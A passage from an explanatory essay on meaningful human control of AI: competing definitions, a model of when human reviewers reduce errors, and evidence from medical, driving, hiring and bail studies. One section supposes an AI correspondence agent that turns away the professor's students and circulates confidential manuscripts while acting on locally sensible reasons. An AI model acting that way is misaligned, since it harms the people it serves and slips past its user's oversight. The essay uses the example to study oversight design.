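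Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is more useful for a car, where a driver, a manufacturer and a regulator all have roles and may have conflicting duties. It also fits the different purposes of control, with tracking serving safety and tracing serving responsibility. Whether tracing always leads to someone who can fairly be blamed is a separate dispute.

### Is the term too vague or too strict?

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that people who demand meaningful human control know what they are asking for. According to CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a summary from the University of Bonn, he asks which humans should have control, and whether the control itself must be meaningful or people must keep control over the things that are meaningful in life. He also asks whether each designer, operator, subject and government has the control it needs, and whether they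 are controlling the training data, the inputs or the outputs. *Human-controllable AI* also concludes that the term has no universally accepted definition and that its unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in legislation.

This objection is strong against a law that only uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but much weaker against one that says who must control what. Lawmakers can use Robbins's questions to write such a law. A hospital could decide that engineers control the training data of a diagnostic system, that doctors control whether anyone acts on its outputs, and that patients can refuse its use. The question about what is meaningful in life is different because it concerns which activities people should hand over at all. *Meaningful human control* (2021) took a more practical approach by deriving four properties of a system from tracking and tracing.

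A definition can also be so demanding that no autonomous system could meet it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls some versions bans in disguise. Requiring a person to take part in every individual attack would exclude any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, including anti-missile systems that many people find unobjectionable. Requiring a driver to approve every manoeuvre would likewise exclude driverless cars.

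Some campaigners have called for a ban openly. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as writing that "only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can effectively guarantee" such control. The charge of disguising a ban is fair against Article 36's demand for a positive human action in each attack. It is less fair against the general list by Roff and Moyes, whom Wood also criticizes, since that list lets another system intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that the weapons of their time would fail their test if they started attacks unsupervised in complex surroundings, but allow that future weapons might pass. A definition that amounts to a ban may still be right if people are owed human involvement in each decision, but its proponents should then argue for the ban openly.

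Wood also thinks that tracking requires too much of the machine. Suppose a colleague who becomes ill in the cold visits Wood's office, and Wood forgets to turn up the heating. The thermostat has no information about the illness, so it doesn't track this moral reason. But Wood set the temperature and still controls it, even though Wood has used that control badly. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where each bullet lands.

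The reply is that tracking applies to the whole system, including the people in it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio stress that the people can supply the responsiveness, so a simple thermostat with a considerate owner would meet the condition. When the owner forgets, the office as a whole fails the condition because it doesn't respond to the colleague's illness. That verdict is right for someone who wants to keep the colleague well, but Wood's is better for deciding who is to blame, because the forgetful owner could have chosen otherwise.

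Like Trabucco, Wood thinks control lies in the limits people set before they release a system. An anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer could be acceptable in an empty area but not near a building site. Whoever deploys it must know its weaknesses and choose the place, the time and the description of the target accordingly. People can then keep control without watching the system, though Wood assumes that it doesn't go on learning while in use. Wood also thinks responsible users should avoid open-ended programs, but many people want AI agents because their tasks are open-ended.

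### When the system sets its own intermediate goals

Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles a professor's correspondence and sets its own smaller goals. It sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked. The professor cares deeply about her students and would be dismayed. Similarly, the agent may have a sensible reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen times it has circulated confidential work widely.

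On the scale of reasons, the agent tracks the near ones but not the distant ones. Approving each message wouldn't necessarily help, since no single message is wrong, and it would remove the point of having an agent. Reviewing only overall patterns would catch the problem after the students had already lost their meetings. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight has to cover both individual outputs and an agent's whole course of actions, including what it discloses and which decisions it delegates.

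A human secretary might have made the same mistake, but would probably have learned from colleagues and from conversation what the professor cares about. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can count on an AI agent to pick up values in this way, so the professor has to state them. They propose a written "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the work and their priority;
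- what the agent may and may not do;
- the wider values and norms to consider when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back.

The professor writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and she then inspects the record and revises the agenda. Technical barriers, such as limits on which tools the agent can use, help enforce the agenda.

This extends tracking to a system whose steps nobody has chosen in advance, but it depends on the professor noticing what she left out. A trigger could warn her that the agent is turning away too many students only if someone had thought to count them. Baum and colleagues expect the first agenda to be incomplete and rely on later inspection to correct it. Their account is philosophical, and it would take an experiment to show whether busy people find such patterns in long records.

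Some conflicts may have no correct solution. Baum and colleagues mention a student who needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to single out one best action, and that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. An agent that perfectly followed all the professor's reasons might still have no basis for choosing between the student and the funder. If it picks one anyway, the choice comes from its design or from chance, not from her. Returning such cases to her would restore her control, provided the agent recognizes them.

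Tracing also becomes harder. The person responsible must be able to understand the system's possible effects, but the professor can't list the effects of intermediate goals that the agent hasn't chosen yet. She can know what it has permission to do, which is a good reason to keep permissions narrow. Even narrow permissions may not be enough if the agent passes work to other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* requires records that show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence they had and when they could have intervened. Without such records, an investigator can't trace an outcome to anyone.

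### The definitions applied to one car

One way to choose among these definitions is to start with the purpose of the control. Tracking suits safety because it concerns what the system does. If the purpose is to assign responsibility, tracing is suitable because it concerns what people understood. The requirements listed in the weapons debate are easier to check than either condition, and a regulator could treat meeting them as evidence that both conditions hold. If people are owed a human decision each time, only a rule like Article 36's is sufficient, and it will exclude many autonomous systems.

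The table applies each definition to the supervised car in the 2016 crash. The definitions written for weapons and for AI agents apply to it by analogy.

| Definition | Who must do what | When | The supervised car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Informed operator starts each attack and is accountable for it | At each attack | Fails if each manoeuvre needs a human action; could pass if starting the trip is enough |
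| Roff and Moyes | Developers make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent; informed user starts it; someone or something can intervene; people are accountable | Before, during and after use | Weak control: the driver could brake, but the car was unreliable with crossing lorries |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Operator makes an informed decision; developers test the system; operator has training | Before use and when deciding to use it | Doubtful: the driver chose Autopilot, perhaps without the training to supervise it |
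| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracking | People and machine together respond to the relevant human reasons | Whenever the system acts | Fails: the car neither saw the lorry nor stopped for an inattentive driver |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing | At least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility | From design to use | Probably fails: the maker knew the limits and the driver had the responsibility |
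| Veluwenkamp | System responds to the reasons people ought to have; tracing alone settles who is responsible | Whenever the system acts | Fails: the lorry was a reason to brake, whatever anyone believed |
| Wood | Deployer knows the system's weaknesses and limits its use to fit them | Before release | People had control if they could choose the road, but used it badly by allowing a road with crossing lorries |
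| Baum and colleagues | User states purposes, limits, values and hand-back conditions, then inspects and revises | Before and after each period of use, and when the system hands back a decision | Fails unless the car has a safe response for when it hands back control and nobody takes it |

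## Checking whether a human makes the system safer

Davidovic holds that a person included for safety should stay only if evidence shows that they make the system safer. Even someone good at the job can fail this test. The reason is clearest in the case of a reviewer, someone who checks a system's individual outputs and may change them.

### An error model for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose that a machine decides whether each patient needs more tests, and a reviewer looks at every decision and may reverse it. The result depends on three rates:

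- the machine's error rate, *e*;
- the reviewer's catch rate, *c*, which is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects;
- the reviewer's false override rate, *w*, which is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

The errors that the reviewer misses come to e(1 − c) of all decisions. The errors that the reviewer introduces come to (1 − e)w. The error rate after review is therefore:

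e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review helps only if this is lower than e. That simplifies to ec > (1 − e)w, which means the reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce.

A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs would lower a 10% error rate to 7.7%, but would raise a 1% error rate to about 3.5%. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions. Its last column shows the machine with the 1% error rate when the reviewer looks only at the riskiest cases.

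| Per 10,000 decisions | 10% machine, all reviewed | 1% machine, all reviewed | 1% machine, riskiest 5% reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's errors | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 500 | 50 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer introduces | 270 | 297 | 13 |
| Errors after review | 770 | 347 | 83 |

When a machine is accurate, a reviewer has few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil. This reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct when the machine's error rate is w/(c + w), or about 5.7%, and does more harm than good below that. So an upgrade to the machine can make a useful reviewer harmful, and the organization may not notice. If the machine's error rate is 1%, the reviewer can still point to 50 mistakes they corrected. The 297 they introduced are harder to see, because often nobody finds out that the machine was right.

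Even a reviewer who caught every error made by the machine with a 1% error rate would make the results worse overall if they wrongly changed more than about 1% of its correct outputs. If the reviewer caught only half the errors, the limit would be about 0.5%.

### Reviewing only the risky cases

A better remedy is selective review, in which the person sees only the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. The machine might flag cases where its confidence is low, the input is unusual or a second system gives a different answer.

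Suppose 5% of cases are flagged for review, and they contain 60% of the errors made by the machine with a 1% error rate. Then 60 of the 500 flagged cases are wrong, an error rate of 12%, well above the reviewer's break-even point. Reviewing only these cases corrects 30 errors and introduces about 13, so the overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.83%.

This gain depends on how well the flag picks out errors. If the flagged cases contained only a quarter of the errors, their error rate would be 5% and the reviewer would do slight harm. Selective review also leaves the other 9,500 cases unchecked, including the 40 errors in them. It suits a machine that makes most of its errors when its confidence is low, because it catches few of the errors made with high confidence.

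### What the error rate leaves out

The model weights all errors equally, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. If each mistake the reviewer corrects would have done six times as much harm as each mistake they introduce, reviewing all of the 1% machine's decisions becomes just worthwhile.

Rare catastrophes are an extreme case of some errors doing more harm than others. A supervisor might make a system slightly worse for ten years and then prevent a disaster that outweighs all the small errors. This is a legitimate reason to keep a supervisor, but without further evidence it would justify keeping any supervisor on any system. Anyone who makes this argument should show that the supervisor would recognize the disaster and could stop it, for example by testing them in a simulator.

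The model also treats the machine's error rate as fixed, but an attacker can raise it by finding inputs that the machine gets wrong and sending more of them. A 1% error rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't predict the rate under attack. If the attacker finds inputs that the machine gets wrong with high confidence, those errors will also get past selective review.

Similarly, a rate measured in one place may not hold in another. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when researchers tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors using it hadn't recognized how poor it was because each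 of them saw its alerts one patient at a time. A reviewer may correct individual outputs for years without learning the error rate that determines whether their work is useful.

The catch rate and the false override rate can differ from one machine to another. People may check less carefully when errors become rare, so a catch rate measured with a poor machine may not hold for a good one.

### Experiments with people and AI together

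Many experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to buy the AI. Deciding whether to keep the person requires comparing the person and the AI working together with the AI alone, and far fewer experiments include the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

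The average combines two opposite effects, which match the error model. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble review.

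Two tasks from one of the experiments show the split. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If we treat the participants as checking the AI's answers, those classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, while those judging hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

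In October 2026 the same team published a much larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and on those the combination again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The loss has therefore persisted with newer systems, and these averages show no sign that people and AI now work together better.

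The newer analysis also gives some support for having people and AI handle separate parts of a task. Combinations that divided the work this way did better than others. The 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments, too few to draw a conclusion. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

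Neither average is a reliable prediction for a particular system, because results vary enormously between experiments and the pooled figures mix accuracy with speed and quality. The baseline is also somewhat too hard to beat, because it is the better of two performers, picked after the experiment, and in a small experiment the better score is partly luck. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

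A trial with doctors produced an especially large gap. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual resources. Newer models have since far surpassed GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors decided for themselves what to ask GPT-4 and how much of its reply to use, rather than reviewing a finished answer. The trial therefore shows that access to a better diagnostician did little for them, but not how well they would have reviewed its answers.

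Laboratory experiments are good evidence about everyday accuracy but poor evidence about emergencies, because they also seldom include the rare problems a supervisor is there to catch. Someone who judges 40 cases has a 0.4% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000. Researchers can plant such a problem, but then it is no longer rare, and participants who have just seen several errors may be more watchful than an operator who hasn't seen one for months.

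### Breast screening

The largest randomized trial of AI in a real medical service is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

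The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of more than about 18% with AI support, which is within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

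This is strong evidence that the new arrangement is at least as good as the old one, and it justifies removing the second reader from most scans. However, a radiologist still read every scan, and no group of women had their scans read by the software alone. The trial therefore can't show whether the first reader is still needed, how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected, or how many mistakes they added.

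It also leaves some medical questions open. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, says it is a sign of real benefit that most of them were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. Caution seems right, since even a small invasive cancer might never have troubled the patient. England launched a larger trial in November 2026, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

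MASAI used the software's score to decide where to spend human attention, which is a mild form of selective review. A programme could go further and have radiologists read only the scans with the top score, but *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows the danger in this. The newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with the older version. It gave that score to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, almost the same share as before. Some interval cancers probably weren't visible on the scan, so no reader could have found them. Even so, anyone who judged the score only by the cancers already known from screening would overestimate the share of important cancers that get the top score.

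In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Sánchez reports how often radiologists at each level of experience gave the correct rating. Those figures give a catch rate and a false override rate, which we can use in the error model to check whether the radiologists improved on advice that was wrong 30% of the time.

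| Radiologists | Correct despite wrong advice (catch rate) | Wrong despite correct advice (false override rate) | Errors after review, from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

The radiologists relied too much on wrong advice and too often discounted correct advice. Only the very experienced ones did better than the advice, and only slightly. The scale has more than two grades, so some of these errors may be small disagreements. The advice was far worse than that of software in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but its percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold in a clinic.

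A reviewer's unaided skill is a poor guide to how many of a system's errors they will catch when working with it. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A hospital that relied on the unaided figure would have overestimated the safeguard by 32 percentage points. The researchers had included unusually many AI errors in the test, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

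These results are compatible with MASAI. The programme as a whole can improve even when radiologists do badly on the cases where the software is wrong, if those cases are rare and the software helps on the others. But the improvement then comes mainly from the software, so it doesn't prove that the radiologists are an effective check on it.

### Driverless taxis and their remote helpers

Driving is the best test of the claim that removing people makes a system safer, because driverless taxis now have a long record on public roads. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

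The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage records in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these are never reported to the police. Even without this correction, Waymo's cars would have roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

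The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. For injury crashes, the figure was 81%, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). IIHS also warns that federal data aren't good enough to monitor the cars continuously as their numbers grow.

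Critics dispute how broadly these results apply. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the engineer Philip Koopman says that nobody has enough data to know anything about deaths, and that getting enough will take about a billion miles. A rough calculation supports him. About 36,600 people die in crashes over the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year, so average drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles.

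Another dispute is over which humans to compare the cars with. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That suits predictions of what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but a sober professional would be harder to beat. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller rejects the claim, and there is good reason to doubt it, since Waymo's published miles come from other cities and the human rate of serious crashes differs almost fourfold even between Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo says that no public data allow a proper comparison with taxi drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models, so newer vehicles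 alone don't explain the advantage.

Empty cars are a subtler problem, because a taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of automated driving systems (ADS) from all companies with human crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That share applies to how bad a crash is once it has happened, not to the reduction in crashes per mile. Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is in the car, are down by a similar amount, 82%.

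Jang also found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars could be causing some of the crashes in which they are hit by braking suddenly, which would explain part of this difference, though Jang saw no sign of such braking in how the cars were moving at impact.

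So for injuries on city streets without snow, the evidence is strong that Waymo's service is safer than the drivers it replaces. But the service still includes people. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a car contacts remote staff when it is uncertain, and that they don't watch the cars to spot trouble. This is selective review in which the car chooses the cases, so it can work only when the car detects that it needs help.

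Human intervention can also introduce errors. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. In the error model, this was a false override, because the system was acting correctly until a person intervened. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software after similar incidents.

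Remote staff have other tasks too. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This work is useful but doesn't prevent crashes. Distance limits what else remote staff can do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, puts Waymo's average one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for the half who work abroad. Agents also need time to understand the scene, so they can guide a stopped car but can hardly prevent an imminent crash. Tesla gives its remote staff more control than most companies do, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

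The crash figures therefore cover cars and remote staff together, so they can't show what the staff contribute. All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed such advice. All seven refused to say how often their staff intervene. Without knowing how often the cars request help and how many of the answers are right, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the staff make the service safer, or whether a fleet would do as well if its cars waited instead of asking.

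## Checking whether a human makes decisions fairer

Fairness is another reason, besides safety, to keep a human reviewer. Suppose software recommends stopping a woman's unemployment benefit because she missed three appointments. It may be right about most people who miss three appointments, but an official who talks to her might learn that she was in hospital. He might also show mercy even if the rule applies to her. At the very least, she gets a hearing and reasons she can dispute. She may value this even if officials make more mistakes than the software overall.

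People who would rather automate such decisions also argue that automation is fairer. Software gives the same answer to the same facts, and it answers quickly, which matters to someone waiting in jail. Officials and employers are less consistent. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites experiments in which recruiters preferred CVs with male names to otherwise identical ones with female names, and called back applicants with "white-sounding" names more often than those with African-American names. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites a simulation suggesting that if an algorithm decided who stays in jail before trial, crime could fall by up to 24% without more people in jail, and racial disparities could fall too.

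The two sides often mean different things by fairness:

- Equal error rates between groups. For example, harmless black and white defendants should be equally likely to get a wrongly high risk score.
- Individual consideration. The decision should take account of what matters about this person, including facts that the designers left out.
- The right to contest. The person should be able to learn the reasons, challenge the facts or the rule, and get a wrong decision changed.

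A system can be fair in one of these ways without being fair in the others. Software may have equal error rates across groups but give nobody a chance to be heard, and an official who considers everyone individually may still be kinder to some groups than to others.

### Equal error rates between groups

A reviewer can make decisions more accurate for every group but less equal between groups. Suppose software wrongly labels 10% of harmless defendants as dangerous in each of two groups. A judge corrects half of these mistakes in the first group but only a fifth in the second, and adds no new ones. The error rate falls to 5% in the first group and 8% in the second.

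Early experiments found that people treat similar advice differently depending on race. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid online workers to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge its accuracy or their own. Seeing it also led them to predict higher risks for black defendants and lower risks for white ones. In a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added loan decisions and again found that people didn't rely on the score more when it was more accurate. The participants were not judges or bankers, so we can learn little about courts or banks from the size of these effects. But the experiments gave a good reason to test the person and the score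 together, since testing the score alone would have missed the racial difference in how people responded to it.

EU law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested with professionals whether it does. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. They then trained software to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

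Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, drawn from these applicants, as if hiring them or lending to them. About a third saw recommendations from the fair software, a third saw recommendations from the generic software and a third saw none. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. The display also showed the marks the software gave for being male or German, so participants could have discounted them.

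Participants followed the generic software, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair version. Without software, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

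The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion well, but whether it supports the second half depends on what the participants' choices are compared with. Even when the software rated one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They must therefore have reduced the generic software's bias toward men, compared with letting it choose by itself. But they did so by ignoring advice in general, and they reduced the effect of the fair software's advice just as much. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair software partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences did affect the choices, but no more with software than without it.

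The professionals also had little incentive to correct the discrimination. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had performed, and the generic software was the more accurate of the two versions, at about 91% against 85%. Most participants would have earned more by following either version. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. An employer who wants overseers to correct discrimination should therefore tell them so, and not pay them only for results that discrimination improves.

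A field study from Denmark is more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, look for candidates in a database of over 180,000 CVs. Software offers them a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they can use or skip before doing their own search. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the share of available women that recruiters contacted by the share of available men, so a ratio of 0.8 means a woman had 80% of a man's chance of being contacted. If recruiters had contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and searched by themselves, and 0.85 when they used the list and then searched.

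Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together were fairer than either alone. However, the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The software's own ratio was 0.71 on the jobs where they used the list. Given the number of jobs of each kind, it must have been about 0.68 on the rest.

| Ratio of women's to men's chances | Recruiters skipped the list | Recruiters used the list |
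| --- | --- | --- |
| Software's top candidates | about 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Candidates whom recruiters contacted | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Improvement | about 0.13 | 0.14 |

The recruiters improved on the software by nearly the same amount in both cases. So the gain from people is fairly convincing, but most of the extra gain from combining them with the software may come from the choice of jobs. It's also unclear how the recruiters made the results fairer, because the search results hide names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers think that closer scrutiny led to fairer choices, since the ratio was higher among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those they only saw. The ratio doesn't measure errors, though, because nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well.

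Courts have the same difficulty. If a judge demands bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have behaved without it. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, partly overcame this problem. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who run first hearings saw a risk assessment in a random half of cases. The assessment used age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to estimate whether the arrestee would miss court or commit a new crime. It then recommended either release without payment or cash bail. One of the county's aims was to reduce racial disparities.

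*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations, but nothing else changed. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it, and the measures of racial fairness were no different. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which used preliminary data from the trial, had found signs that the assessment widened an existing gap between men and women by making commissioners more lenient towards women. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

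No group in the trial had the software decide alone. But because chance determined who saw the assessment, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could use interim data on 1,891 cases to calculate limits on how well it would have done. They found that following the software automatically would have imposed bail on more people who would have behaved without it than the commissioners did, and that this excess was especially large for non-white arrestees. For violent crime, the commissioners did better than the software even if one needless bail counts only 0.35 times as much as one release followed by a violent offence. For missed court dates, they did better only if one needless bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as one release followed by a missed date.

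This is evidence that a person can be fairer than a machine, but the machine was a poor one. Griffin and colleagues suspect that it was bad at telling high-risk arrestees from low-risk ones, and the county could have made its formula more lenient. They also estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so better predictions could not have helped much.

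Equal treatment of groups is therefore a weak reason to add a reviewer without testing first. The recruiters and commissioners were fairer than their software, but the professionals in the European experiment let discrimination through. An organization can test whether its reviewers make decisions fairer by comparing results for each group with and without them. If the software is biased, correcting it is more dependable than hoping people will notice.

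### Individual consideration

The best evidence that reviewers can recognize a wrong recommendation comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each call. The workers decide whether to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk calls uninvestigated. The software miscalculated some of the scores, partly because it read facts about a family's past as zero.

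De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the software arrived. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. The workers had noticed real differences between the cases, since the social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

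The staff took the software's scores into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases with the highest correct scores, up from 58%. They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the fault wrongly put in the group needing a supervisor's approval to drop, compared with 66% for that group as a whole.

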